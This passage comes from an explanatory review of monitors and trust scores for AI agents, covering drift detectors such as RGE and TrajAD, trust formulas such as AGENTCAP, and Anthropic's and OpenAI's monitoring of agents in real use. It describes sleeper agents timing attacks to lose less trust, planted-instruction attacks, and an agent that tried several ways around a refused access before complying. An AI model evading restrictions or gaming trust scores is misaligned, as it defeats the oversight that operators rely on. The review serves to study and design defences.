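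Advani trained the model on 5,752 good plans. For the test, GPT-5 created faulty plans by inserting one to three wrong steps into good ones. For example, it added a search for new apps to a plan for checking a phone customer's roaming charges and adding international calling. The model reached an F1 of 0.88 on one collection of plans and 0.94 on another, which implies it flagged about 5% of the good plans. On two outside collections of security tests and failure logs, its recall was 0.86 and 0.92. Those recall figures mean little without a false-alarm rate, which can't be calculated because the collections contain no normal runs.

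Trajectory Guard's main advantage is speed. A check took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 557 to 735 milliseconds for three larger language models that Advani called over the internet. At that speed, a system could run a check before every action, but Advani tested complete plans, so the results don't show how well Trajectory Guard would judge only the steps taken so far. Its F1 averaged 0.92, slightly below the 0.95 of the most accurate larger model. It also fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of eleven or more, because Trajectory Guard summarises every plan in just 128 numbers, regardless of length.

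### TrajAD: where did the run go wrong?

Rollback depends on knowing where the error began, so Liu and colleagues trained their verifier, TrajAD, to return a verdict and the number of the first wrong step. They designed it to run checks at fixed intervals.

TrajBench is a dataset of 63,484 agent runs for training, half of them containing a known error. Each faulty run starts as a good run from mathematics, reasoning, coding, web navigation or household tasks. One step is changed, and a language model continues the run as though the error were real. Some errors make the task fail, such as a wrong tool call, and others waste effort, such as a loop. In a third group, the closest to drift, the agent carries on although the task is finished or has become impossible. Annotators reviewed 500 runs and agreed with the labelled error step in 94.5% of them.

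TrajAD is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Macro-F1 in this table is the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty runs.

| Model and test | Detection (macro-F1) | Error located |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without training, all tasks | 70.43% | 5.54% |
| TrajAD, all tasks | 81.81% | 53.75% |
| Qwen3-4B without training, household tasks | 70.89% | 11.48% |
| TrajAD trained without household tasks, household tasks | 83.09% | 38.25% |
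| TrajAD trained on everything, household tasks | 83.84% | 52.54% |

The model was credited with locating an error only if it named the right step and gave a description that roughly matched the true one. Liu and colleagues required the description because models often guessed the step number without knowing what was wrong. The model detected errors almost as well on an unfamiliar kind of task, but its ability to locate them did not carry over as well. A larger model didn't help either, since a trained 8-billion-parameter version reached a macro-F1 of only 78.97%.

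A success rate of 53.75% is low for automatic rollback. The error stays in the run if the agent doesn't go back far enough, while going back too far makes it repeat good work, and in the clinic it might message the patient twice. The rate could be lower in practice, because TrajBench places most of its errors in the middle of a run. In *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of failed coding runs, an automatic diagnosis found the decisive error 54% to 57% of the time when it was in the middle, but only 19% to 26% when it was in the first fifth. After an early mistake, the whole run is consistently wrong and has no clear turning point. The renewal agent that misreads the dose at its first step would be an example.

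A single step number also cannot describe an agent that goes wrong and then recovers. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) addresses this for planted instructions by labelling every step as harmless, the point where the attack entered, hijacked, or containing an attack that the agent resisted. Its detector found the exact entry point in 98.7% of attacked runs. However, the data are synthetic and come from a single generator, and a simple lookup that exploits a regularity in them classifies runs with 86% accuracy.

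Liu and colleagues report no experiment in which an agent rolls back and retries, so it is unknown whether TrajAD would help agents finish more tasks. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* provides the nearest evidence. It used fixed rules to detect loops and skipped stages of work, such as submitting a software patch without testing it. With monitoring and advice, the share of software issues that the agents resolved rose by 5.0 to 15.2 percentage points across six combinations of model and benchmark. Much of this gain came from using a stronger language model to write the advice. On the harder benchmark, the same rules with standard messages raised the share by only 1.7 to 5.8 points, compared with 5.5 to 15.2 points for the full system.

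### RGE: is this still the authorised task?

TrajAD's tests used complete runs, but a live monitor has to judge a run before it finishes, which can be substantially harder. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that, among monitors that read a model's reasoning, those that had to decide after every step did worse than those that saw the whole text, partly because each extra decision was another chance to raise a false alarm.

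The monitor that He and colleagues propose, RGE, is designed for prefixes. Its name stands for role, goal and evidence. If the renewal agent changed the clinic's prescribing settings, it would depart from its role. If it renewed a different drug, it would depart from its goal, and if it relied on a potassium value that it had never looked up, it would lack evidence. RGE works as follows:

1. Before the run, a language model turns the request into a short list of required completions, usually two to six. Each comes with a note on what would prove it done and is marked as core or supporting. For the renewal, the list might be a recent potassium result, a drafted order and a message to the patient.
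2. After each step, one call to a language model fills in a form with fixed options. One field records whether the object of the step is required by the task, is a prerequisite, has merely come up earlier, or has no basis at all. Others cover the agent's role, the logic of the step, any widening of scope and any work after completion.
3. Ordinary code updates the list of completions. It ticks one off only if the step's action and result support it, so an agent cannot close an item by mentioning it.
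4. The code converts the form into three deviations between 0 and 1, called r, g and e, where 0 means full agreement with the request.
5. It combines these into a score for the step, adds that to a running total, and decides whether to raise an alarm.

The language model never gives an overall verdict. The same forms always produce the same scores, and a reviewer can trace an alarm back to the field that caused it. The designers chose the weights themselves, without fitting them to data, and fixed them before the main tests. An error in filling in the form directly affects the score.

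The score for a step is

uₜ = 0.34rₜ + 0.33gₜ + 0.33eₜ + 0.25φₜ.

The last term, φ, is zero unless all three deviations exceed 0.40. It then measures how far they have jointly gone beyond that point, as the geometric mean of (r − 0.4)/0.6, (g − 0.4)/0.6 and (e − 0.4)/0.6. The running total is

sₜ = 0.85sₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

so that old deviations fade but several small ones in a row add up. RGE raises an alarm if u reaches 0.75 or s reaches 0.65. It also does so if separate rules, based on certain form entries and a moving average of u, call for bringing the agent back to its task or containing it. A milder label, "justify", is only a warning. Because s can never be smaller than u, the threshold of 0.65 is always crossed first. The threshold of 0.75 therefore adds no alarms of its own, although it still helps to decide how strong the intervention should be.

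#### Three steps by hand

Suppose the renewal agent has read the record, checked the potassium, drafted the lisinopril order and messaged the patient, all without any deviation. The task is complete, but the agent carries on. At step 5, it opens the patient's other prescriptions. The form records that these have come up in the record but are not part of the task, which counts as 0.60, and that the reason for the step is implied, which counts as 0.75. The evidence deviation is then

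e₅ = 1 − (0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.75) ≈ 0.33.

Suppose that similar calculations give r₅ = 0.46 and g₅ = 0.50. Since e is below 0.40, φ is zero and

u₅ = 0.34 × 0.46 + 0.33 × 0.50 + 0.33 × 0.33 ≈ 0.43.

| Step | r | g | e | φ | u | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Opens the other prescriptions | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 6. Looks up a kidney test for one of them | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
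| 7. Drafts a renewal for it | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 1.50 |

Step 6 is no more suspicious than step 5, but the total rises to 0.85 × 0.43 + 0.43 ≈ 0.80 and RGE raises an alarm. A monitor that used only u would not have raised one until step 7. If the system pauses the agent at step 6, the agent never drafts the unrequested order at step 7.

Accumulation can cause false alarms in long runs. A harmless run with a steady deviation of 0.10 per step would set off an alarm at step 23, while one that stayed below 0.0975 never would. The longest run in RGE's main experiment had 18 steps, so the experiment could not show how often such false alarms happen.

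### What RGE detected

He and colleagues built 248 runs from 80 tasks. Of these runs, 80 were harmless, 81 drifted and 87 only seemed to make progress. The tasks involved desktop software, questions about companies' financial reports, and queries to an intensive-care database, taken from a test set made for the GuardAgent system. Claude Opus 4.6 produced every run. In the drifting runs, it followed the harmless version up to a chosen step and then received an instruction to deviate. Three other models took turns filling in RGE's forms.

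With the two larger models, GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-9B, the F1 for drift was above 93% in all three areas. RGE flagged none of the 80 harmless runs with GPT-4o and two with Qwen3.5-9B. On the intensive-care queries, RGE caught all 30 drifting runs with both models and flagged none of the 30 harmless ones, though 30 runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With the smallest model, Gemma-4-E4B-it, RGE also raised no false alarms but missed more of the drift in the clinical runs.

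A monitor can have high recall and still fire at the wrong moment. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail with 847 text patterns that caught 86% of rogue coding runs. More than three-quarters of its alerts came while the agent was still behaving properly, and its timing was no better than random. RGE's timing was much better. With Qwen3.5-9B, all of its alarms on the intensive-care runs came at the step where the drift began, and those on desktop runs came 0.83 steps late on average. These figures are approximate, because when another model marked the start of the drift in 21 runs, it agreed exactly with the labels only 63.2% of the time.

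RGE's developers built its drift categories around its own three axes, so the experiment mainly shows that RGE can recognise the kinds of drift it was designed for. They have not yet released the code or the runs for others to test. The monitor used about 3,900 to 5,300 tokens per step, so it needs far more compute than a small model like Trajectory Guard.

#### The comparison with other monitors

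He and colleagues ran four existing systems on the same data, one of them in two versions. The figures are averages over the three areas and, for systems that use a language model, over the three models.

| Monitor | Drift F1 | Seeming-progress F1 | Harmless runs not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, three general rules | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.1% |
| R-Judge, one step | 28.6% | 1.2% | 99.1% |
| R-Judge, three steps | 32.3% | 0.0% | 99.6% |
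| AgentAuditor, whole run | 29.5% | 0.7% | 99.6% |
| MAS-Shield | 66.0% | 67.9% | 3.4% |
| RGE | 86.2% | 34.3% | 99.1% |

These systems were built for other purposes. R-Judge and AgentAuditor use a language model to judge whether a run is safe, and drifting runs often contain nothing unsafe in the usual sense. AgentSpec had only three rules, against deleting files, sending data out and touching system files, so its result of zero doesn't show how it would perform with rules written for each task. MAS-Shield, a defence for groups of agents, flagged nearly everything, which helps explain why it looks strong on runs that only seem to make progress. Flagging every run would have given F1 scores of about 67% and 68%.

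The table suggests that more context alone is not enough, since AgentAuditor was given the complete run and did no better than R-Judge did with three steps. RGE's use of the request seems to matter more. When the researchers paired a harmless run with a different task description, RGE scored the mismatched pair higher almost every time, with AUCs between 0.962 and 0.999.

### Runs that only seem to make progress

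RGE did much worse on runs in which the agent appeared to be working but closed no open requirement, relied on weak evidence or continued after the task was done. Across the nine combinations of model and area, the median F1 was 18.2%, ranging from 0% to 98.4%. The best result came from GPT-4o on desktop tasks, where it caught 30 of 31 such runs. On the intensive-care queries, GPT-4o caught one of 30 and Qwen3.5-9B caught three.

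The researchers attribute this to whether the monitor can see that a task is complete. When an agent has to turn the volume to maximum, the slider shows when it has finished. In one run, the agent set the volume at step 4 and then kept "confirming" it, and RGE raised an alarm at step 6. Financial and clinical queries are mostly read-only, so nothing in the environment changes when the agent has its answer. An agent that rereads a record may be padding the run or checking its work as a careful analyst would. In one financial run, the agent had its answer by step 5 and added two cross-checks, and the total peaked at 0.636, just under the 0.65 threshold.

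He and colleagues conclude that no monitor given only the request and the prefix can reliably tell the two apart in read-only work, and that changing the threshold cannot supply the missing evidence. Their own results suggest that the limit is less firm, because some of the evidence was already in the scores. When they made RGE more sensitive, its F1 on these intensive-care runs with Qwen3.5-9B rose from 18.2% to 42.1%. It caught eight of the 30 runs it should have flagged, up from three, and still flagged none of the 30 harmless runs. Because it still missed the other 22, the researchers propose that the environment record more, such as an explicit event when a requirement is met or the source of each piece of evidence.

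## How are trust scores for agents calculated and used?

A trust score carries over from one run to the next, whereas RGE starts every run with a total of zero. Microsoft's (2026) toolkit for governing agents, for example, scores each agent from 0 to 1,000. *Agent Governance Toolkit の Agent Trust によるエージェント信頼性管理*, a Japanese guide to the toolkit, lists the access that each band of scores gives. An agent with 900 points or more has full access, one with 700 to 899 can carry out standard operations, one with 500 to 699 can carry out only restricted operations, and one with fewer than 500 needs approval. Under such a scheme, the clinic's renewal agent might send orders by itself at 920 points but wait for a clinician at 450.

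Researchers have proposed several formulas for an agent's trust score, but most have tested theirs only as part of a larger system or not at all.

### A weighted sum that fades with time

Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, propose a "zero-trust" architecture, in which an agent must prove its identity and authority at every interaction. Their trust score is a weighted sum:

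T = αB + βR + γH + δC.

B measures how closely the agent's recent actions match the expected ones, R is its reputation among other agents, H is its past performance, and C is its compliance with policies and regulations. The weights add up to 1. Without new evidence, the score decays towards zero:

T(t + Δt) = T(t) × e^(−λΔt).

In one example policy, an agent may process documents only if its score is above 0.8 and it meets other conditions, such as holding the right credential. The score also determines how tightly the system confines the agent.

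Huang and colleagues give no values for the weights or for λ, so the values in this example are invented. Suppose the four weights are equal and trust halves every 30 days. An agent that scores only 0.4 for recent behaviour but full marks on the other three components gets 0.85 and keeps its access. If it is then idle for 2.6 days, its score drops to 0.8 and it loses access.

The paper reports no test of the formula, and in its prototype a Gemini model scores agents from their activity history. The confinement formula, Cmax(1 − T) + Cmin, also contains an error that a trial would probably have exposed. For a completely untrusted agent (T = 0), it gives Cmax + Cmin, which exceeds the stated maximum.

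A similar method calculates trust as a moving average. *SGTO-MAS* (2026) calculates the new score as λT + (1 − λ)(S − R), where T is the previous score, S rewards compliance with policy, and R penalises hallucination, unsafe tool use, data leaks and susceptibility to malicious instructions. If λ is 0.9 and S − R is zero for a round, an agent's score falls from 0.80 to 0.72. A further correction prevents new agents from earning a high score after only a few interactions.

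### Counting successes and failures

A Bayesian score estimates the probability that an agent behaves properly and updates that estimate after each outcome. In the simplest version, the system keeps two counts, α for successes and β for failures. Both start at 1 and increase by 1 with each success or failure, respectively. The score is α/(α + β), so a new agent starts at 0.5.

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to decide when an agent may see more sensitive information. An agent can move up one trust level if its score over the last 100 operations exceeds a suggested threshold of 0.98. If every operation had a weight of 1, a new agent would need 49 clean operations in a row. An agent with one violation in its last 100 operations would just pass, at 100/102 ≈ 0.9804, and one with two violations would fail.

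SAFEFLOW gives each operation a weight, c × e^(−k × SF), where SF is the level of the information involved and lower levels are more sensitive. Li and colleagues give no values for c and k, although these determine whether an agent can ever be promoted. With weights of 0.48 or less, even 100 clean operations can't raise the score above 0.98. If c and k are both 1 and the agent works with level-2 information, each operation has a weight of 0.135, and 100 clean operations give a score of only 0.936.

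SAFEFLOW demotes an agent after a single violation, without using statistics. The agent moves to the level just below that of the information it mishandled, so it can no longer see such information.

In tests with 332 deceptive screens, such as a shopping page with a pop-up asking for the user's social security number, ten models with no protection took unsafe actions at rates of 56.3% to 78.9%. The full SAFEFLOW framework reduced the rate to zero for all ten. SAFEFLOW also restricts which information an agent may act on and has another language model check transfers between levels, so the result is weak evidence that the trust rule itself is effective.

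Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, are concerned with sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger sets them off. Their rule counts failures more heavily:

- after a safe outcome, α increases by ω;
- after an unsafe outcome, β increases by ω × Ψ.

Here ω reflects how critical the task is, and Ψ is a penalty much greater than 1. Suppose Ψ is 10, ω is 1, and the counts start at α = 1 and β = 0. An agent that fails once after 50 safe outcomes falls from 1 to 51/61, or 0.84. If it waits for 500 safe outcomes first, it falls only to 501/511, or 0.98. A sleeper agent can thus lose less trust for the same attack by waiting, because the published rule never discards old evidence. SAFEFLOW's window of 100 operations avoids this, but an attack stops affecting the score once the agent has completed another 100 operations.

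### AGENTCAP: removing permissions as trust falls

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires an agent to obtain a short-lived token for each tool call. Before issuing one, the software checks, among other things, whether the call fits a permitted purpose, whether sensitive arguments come from a trusted source, and whether the agent's trust score is high enough. In the paper's example policy for a bank, an agent can send money only if its score is at least 0.8 and it has already checked the balance. The token allows one payment and expires after 30 seconds.

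The score t changes after every outcome:

- after a normal outcome, it becomes t + r(1 − t);
- after an anomalous outcome, it becomes t(1 − d).

By default, the score starts at 0.8, r is 0.01 and d is 0.3. Each normal outcome therefore closes 1% of the gap to full trust, and each anomaly removes 30% of the current score.

| Anomalies in a row | Score | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | nothing |
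| 1 | 0.560 | payments, under the example policy |
| 2 | 0.392 | all write access |
| 3 | 0.274 | all permissions; the system isolates it |

Recovery is much slower. Each normal outcome shrinks the gap between the score and 1 by 1%, so climbing from 0.392 back to 0.8 takes 111 normal outcomes in a row, the smallest n for which 0.608 × 0.99ⁿ is below 0.2. Returning to 0.8 after a single anomaly takes 79.

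Under this rule, a good record gives an agent little protection. An agent with a perfect score of 1 loses all its permissions after four anomalies in a row, only one more than a new agent. A new agent may send money on its first day, because the starting score equals the threshold for payments.

Suresh and Gao also count every refusal by the authorisation software as an anomaly, even when the reason is low trust, so one mistake by the monitor can lead to repeated penalties. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one outcome and the agent's score falls to 0.560. If the agent then tries to make a legitimate payment, it is refused for lack of trust and its score falls to 0.392. If it tries again, its score falls to 0.274 and it loses all its permissions.

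On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through planted instructions, AGENTCAP reduced the attack success rate from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. It also lowered task completion in the absence of attacks, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Suresh and Gao did not run the benchmark without the trust rule, so AGENTCAP's other checks could account for most of the effect. One of these checks rejects a payment if the recipient's name comes only from untrusted text, which would stop many of the attacks regardless of the agent's trust score.

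A separate test varied the trust settings across 23 configurations. The system isolated a misbehaving agent after between one and ten anomalies and never blocked the legitimate request included in each trial. The settings therefore strongly affect how long a misbehaving agent keeps its permissions. The test doesn't show what happens to a well-behaved agent that the monitor sometimes flags by mistake.

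In AGENTCAP, the policy author sets a trust threshold for each permission by hand. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, gives a more general rule that allows an action only if its risk is below the current level of trust. The risk is the highest of three ratings: how confidential the data are, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could spread. Taking the highest means that a low rating on one scale can't offset a high one on another, as it can when likelihood is multiplied by severity. The renewal agent would need less trust to read a potassium result than to send an order.

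### How wrong labels change the score

All these rules depend on someone correctly labelling each outcome as normal or anomalous. Suresh and Gao acknowledge that whoever deploys AGENTCAP must supply the labels for completed calls. The effect of labelling errors can be calculated from the published rule, but Suresh and Gao do not report this calculation.

Suppose an agent never does anything wrong, but the monitor flags a share p of its outcomes at random. Its expected score stops changing when the average gain from normal outcomes equals the average loss from false flags:

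(1 − p) × r(1 − t) = p × dt.

Solving for t gives the level at which the expected score settles:

t* = r(1 − p) / (r(1 − p) + dp).

| Outcomes wrongly flagged | Expected score | Consequence at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | none |
| 1% | 0.77 | too low to send money |
| 2% | 0.62 | too low to send money |
| 5% | 0.39 | no write access |
| 10% | 0.23 | no permissions |

A false-alarm rate of 5% per outcome, which would look respectable in many monitoring papers, is thus enough for a faultless agent to lose write access. The real score would fluctuate around these averages, so an agent with an expected score of 0.39 would often drop below 0.3, where AGENTCAP isolates it. The calculation also somewhat understates the problem, because it leaves out the extra anomalies from refused requests and assumes that the agent can always keep working.

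Missed anomalies make the score too high. If an agent misbehaves in 10% of its outcomes and its monitor raises no false alarms but catches only one incident in ten, its record shows 1% anomalies. Its expected score is then 0.77, the same as that of the faultless agent with 1% false flags. Because their records look the same, no threshold can separate the two agents.

In the clinic, the obvious label is whether a clinician corrected the draft, but an uncorrected draft may still contain errors. If clinicians approve renewals without reading them closely, their inattention will raise the agent's score.

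The formula for t* can also be used to compare scoring rules. With AGENTCAP's default settings, one anomaly counts as much as d/r = 30 normal outcomes. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for a Bayesian score that gradually forgets old outcomes, with the penalty as a free parameter. With a penalty of 3, the score of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75. For an agent with 95% normal outcomes, a simple count gives 0.95, a penalty of 3 gives 0.86, and AGENTCAP's defaults give 0.39. Interpreting a threshold such as 0.8 therefore requires knowing which rule produced the score.

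### Allowing for a short record

An agent with 48 correct outcomes out of 50 has a success rate of 96%, but the true rate could easily be lower. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, deal with this by using the Wilson lower bound, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the true rate:

T = (p̂ + z²/2n − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

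Here p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of outcomes, and z is 1.96. For 48 successes out of 50, the numerator is about 0.932 and the denominator about 1.077, so the score is 0.865.

| Correct outcomes | Success rate | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.000 | 0.566 |
| 48 of 50 | 0.960 | 0.865 |
| 480 of 500 | 0.960 | 0.939 |
| 1,997 of 2,000 | 0.9985 | 0.996 |

The last row shows the renewal agent, whose two thousand drafts needed three corrections. Its score is almost the same as its success rate, but an agent with five perfect drafts still scores close to 0.5, the value that Jlassi and colleagues give an agent with no record.

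The score is designed for agents that share a memory and sometimes write contradictory claims to it. When two claims conflict, the software rates each one, giving equal weight to how recent it is, how good its evidence is and how reliable its source has been. If the two ratings are within 0.05 of each other, the software keeps both claims and leaves the conflict open. The Wilson bound is reserved for high-stakes decisions. The software keeps a separate trust score for each domain and changes it only when someone outside the system has established which claim was right.

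Unlike most work on trust scores, the study compares results with and without learned trust. With learned trust, the software settled 57.7% of cases on a synthetic benchmark, and in 12.7% of those it chose a wrong claim when a correct one was available. With every source's trust fixed at 0.5, it settled 32.6% and made this mistake in 15.5% of them. This evidence is narrow because the reliability figures came from training data from the same benchmark, and the experiment tested how to choose between claims. It did not test the Wilson bound as a condition for giving an agent permissions.

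### TrustBench: several scores for one action

Sharma, Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench*, combine an agent's record with a check of the action it is about to take. The record shows how far the agent's own statements of confidence deserve belief. TrustBench works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the agent answers questions from an existing dataset and states how confident it is. Another language model judges the answers for correctness, informativeness and consistency.
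2. A method called isotonic regression fits a curve that converts stated confidence into expected quality. The only constraint is that the curve may never fall as confidence rises. Each agent has separate curves for each domain.
3. In use, TrustBench intercepts a proposed action before it runs and converts the agent's stated confidence with the right curve.
4. It also runs checks that don't require knowing the right answer, such as whether the cited sources exist and are recent enough.
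5. It combines the two parts, with a weight of 0.3 for confidence and 0.7 for the checks, and decides whether to proceed, warn or block.

Suppose an agent proposes a dose and reports 90% confidence, but its past answers at that confidence level scored only 0.6 on average. If the checks give 0.9, the total is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.81. If a cited guideline turns out not to exist and the checks give 0.4, the total falls to 0.46. TrustBench also returns the separate scores and names the problem, so a clinician can see that the guideline does not exist.

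Sharma and colleagues tested TrustBench on medical exam questions, questions about financial data and general factual questions. Of the harmful actions that agents took when there were no checks, TrustBench let through about 10% to 13%, which the researchers summarise as an 87% reduction. The median check took less than 200 milliseconds. Adjusting for the agent's confidence alone helped only slightly, so nearly all the benefit came from checking the action itself.

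The 87% is best read as recall, because the test set contained actions already known to be harmful. Sharma and colleagues report minimal wrongful blocking and high task completion, but give no number for either. The tasks were question answering, so the harmful "actions" were mostly bad answers, such as an unsupported dose. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents that send orders or change records.

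Applying the checks for one domain to another raised the rate of harm by 25% to 35% in relative terms. If checks let through 12% of harmful actions in their own domain, they would let through about 15% or 16% in another. The paper also claims that specialised checks reduce harm 35% more than generic ones, but the experiment it describes has no generic checker.

### What the designs choose differently

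| System | Scores | When the agent is idle | Fitted to data | Chosen or left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | one | falls towards 0 | nothing | weights and decay rate left open |
| SAFEFLOW | one | no change | nothing | window of 100 and threshold of 0.98 chosen; operation weights left open |
| DynaTrust | one | no change | isolation threshold, by trying many settings | size of the penalty left open |
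| AGENTCAP | one | no change | nothing | starting score, gain and loss chosen |
| Jlassi and colleagues | one per domain | moves towards 0.5 | success rates | equal weights and 30-day half-life chosen |
| TrustBench | several per action | does not apply | confidence curves | 0.3 and 0.7 chosen |
| Nipu and colleagues | five, plus a total | no change | weights of the five scores, from observed failures | penalty and thresholds chosen |

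Designers choose most of the numbers used to decide whether an agent keeps its permissions. Jlassi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not show that equal weights are best. Sharma and colleagues call their weighting empirical but report no comparison with other weights.

#### One number or several

A single trust score is easy to compare with a threshold, but a weighted sum can hide a failure, as with the agent that scored 0.85 despite its poor recent behaviour. Nipu and colleagues keep five separate scores, for accuracy, behaviour, role, social accountability and compliance with institutional rules. Each can depend on the ones before it. If the accuracy score is T₁ and another score T depends on it with strength C, the system replaces T with T × (1 − C(1 − T₁)). It then averages the five scores in a way that gives low values more influence.

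If an agent's accuracy score falls to 0.2 while its other four scores are 0.95, the ordinary average of all five is 0.80, which is high enough for the agent to send money under AGENTCAP's example policy. The harmonic mean, one of the averages that the method allows, is 0.54. If each of the other four scores also depends on accuracy with strength 0.5, they fall to 0.57 and the harmonic mean drops to 0.42.

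Nipu and colleagues prove that the total can't exceed the lowest score multiplied by κ, a factor that depends on the settings. With equal weights and the harmonic mean, κ is 5, so the limit in this example is 5 × 0.2 = 1, which excludes no possible total. A stricter average can bring κ down to 1.5 and the limit to 0.3. Their system also lets the deployer set a minimum for an individual score, which is a simpler way to make low accuracy disqualifying on its own.

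The evidence comes from numerical simulations, in which the long-run score was within 0.007 of the predicted value. This confirms the algebra. Nipu and colleagues assume that an informative check exists for each of the five scores, but it is still unknown whether anyone can build them for a real agent.

#### Decay to zero or to neutral

Score decay prevents an agent from relying on an old record. Microsoft's toolkit and the formula of Huang and colleagues both lower the score of an agent that has shown no positive signals for a while. Jlassi and colleagues instead move the score towards 0.5, halving the distance every 30 days. The table uses a 30-day half-life for both methods.

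| Score before | After 30 idle days, towards 0 | After 30 idle days, towards 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Letting an inactive agent's trust score decay to zero counts inactivity as evidence against it. An agent that a clinic uses only for autumn flu vaccinations would have a score near zero every September. Letting the score decay to a neutral value treats old evidence as out of date, which is more accurate, but it lets a bad agent regain trust by doing nothing. If permissions depend on the score, a sensible compromise would be to let good records fade and keep bad ones until someone has found out what went wrong.

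Neither method is fast enough when the vendor replaces the underlying model, because a week later a score with a 30-day half-life will still mostly reflect the old model's behaviour.

#### Carrying trust from one domain to another

AGENTCAP keeps one score per agent, so a long series of harmless lookups can help an agent qualify for payments. An attacker could exploit this by behaving well on low-stakes tasks and then misbehaving on a high-stakes one. Jlassi and colleagues prevent this by starting every agent at 0.5 in each new domain, however well it has done elsewhere. TrustBench's separate curves also treat trust as specific to a domain, and the higher rate of harm outside the right domain gives some support for this approach.

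Scoring an agent separately in each domain takes more data. An agent with 480 correct outcomes out of 500 has a Wilson lower bound of 0.939. If the same record is split evenly over ten domains, with 48 correct out of 50 in each, the bound for each domain is only 0.865. With a threshold of 0.9, switching from a single score to separate ones would disqualify the agent in all ten domains.

Whoever sets up the scores also has to decide what counts as a domain. Two thousand good lisinopril renewals are strong evidence about the next one but weaker evidence about an opioid renewal, yet a clinic could reasonably group both under "prescriptions". Domains that are too broad give the agent permissions it has not earned, but the agent may never complete enough work in any one domain to earn a high score if they are too narrow.

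## What has the monitoring of agents in real use found?

Most published tests of monitors use benchmarks or simulations. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released figures from agents doing real work. Most of these figures concern software development, and each company was largely measuring its own products.

### A million tool calls scored for risk

The broadest survey is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It covers 998,481 tool calls, drawn at random from the traffic of customers who build on Anthropic's Claude models. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk of 1 means an error would have no consequences, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

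| Group of calls | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting hidden code that leaks access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most calls were low-risk, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest were security tests. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls.

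Retrieving patient records is among the riskier uses that Anthropic lists, although agents mostly did it at someone's request. The risk score of 4.4 is an average, so it doesn't distinguish a doctor opening a patient's chart from a clerk looking up a neighbour. Anthropic treats the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as absolute measurements, so a hospital could not use 4.4 as an alarm threshold.

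The study was also not designed to stop agents' actions. Claude scored each call separately, using the instructions and conversation that came with it, and Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions. The scores therefore can't show how harmless-looking actions add up to drift. Privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the ratings by hand against the underlying data. The analysis also left out groups of calls that came from only a few customers, so an unusual hospital agent might not appear in it.

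The percentages are shares of individual calls, which can make a risk look smaller than it is. If every run consisted of 125 calls and only the last, an email to a customer, was irreversible, then only 0.8% of calls would be irreversible, even though every run contained one. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

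Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users who had run 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This shift may not carry over to medicine, because developers can test a program by running it, while checking an agent's clinical work can take considerable effort.

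### OpenAI's review of finished sessions

OpenAI uses a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to review the coding agents its staff use, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. The monitor reads the whole session, including the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It covers more than 99.9% of these agents' traffic. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it assigns a category and a severity level and sends suspicious cases to people.

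In five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or at most about one per 10,000 runs. Many came from staff deliberately provoking misbehaviour to test the system. No real session reached the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent coherently scheming against its users.

The reviews have been useful. In one case, an agent that was refused access tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged these attempts and changed them. The change made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

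The monitor's alerts can come long after the harm because the 30 minutes begin only when the session ends. If an agent makes a harmful change ten minutes into a three-hour session, the alert may come up to three hours and twenty minutes later. OpenAI hopes that faster reviews will eventually allow it to check actions before they run.

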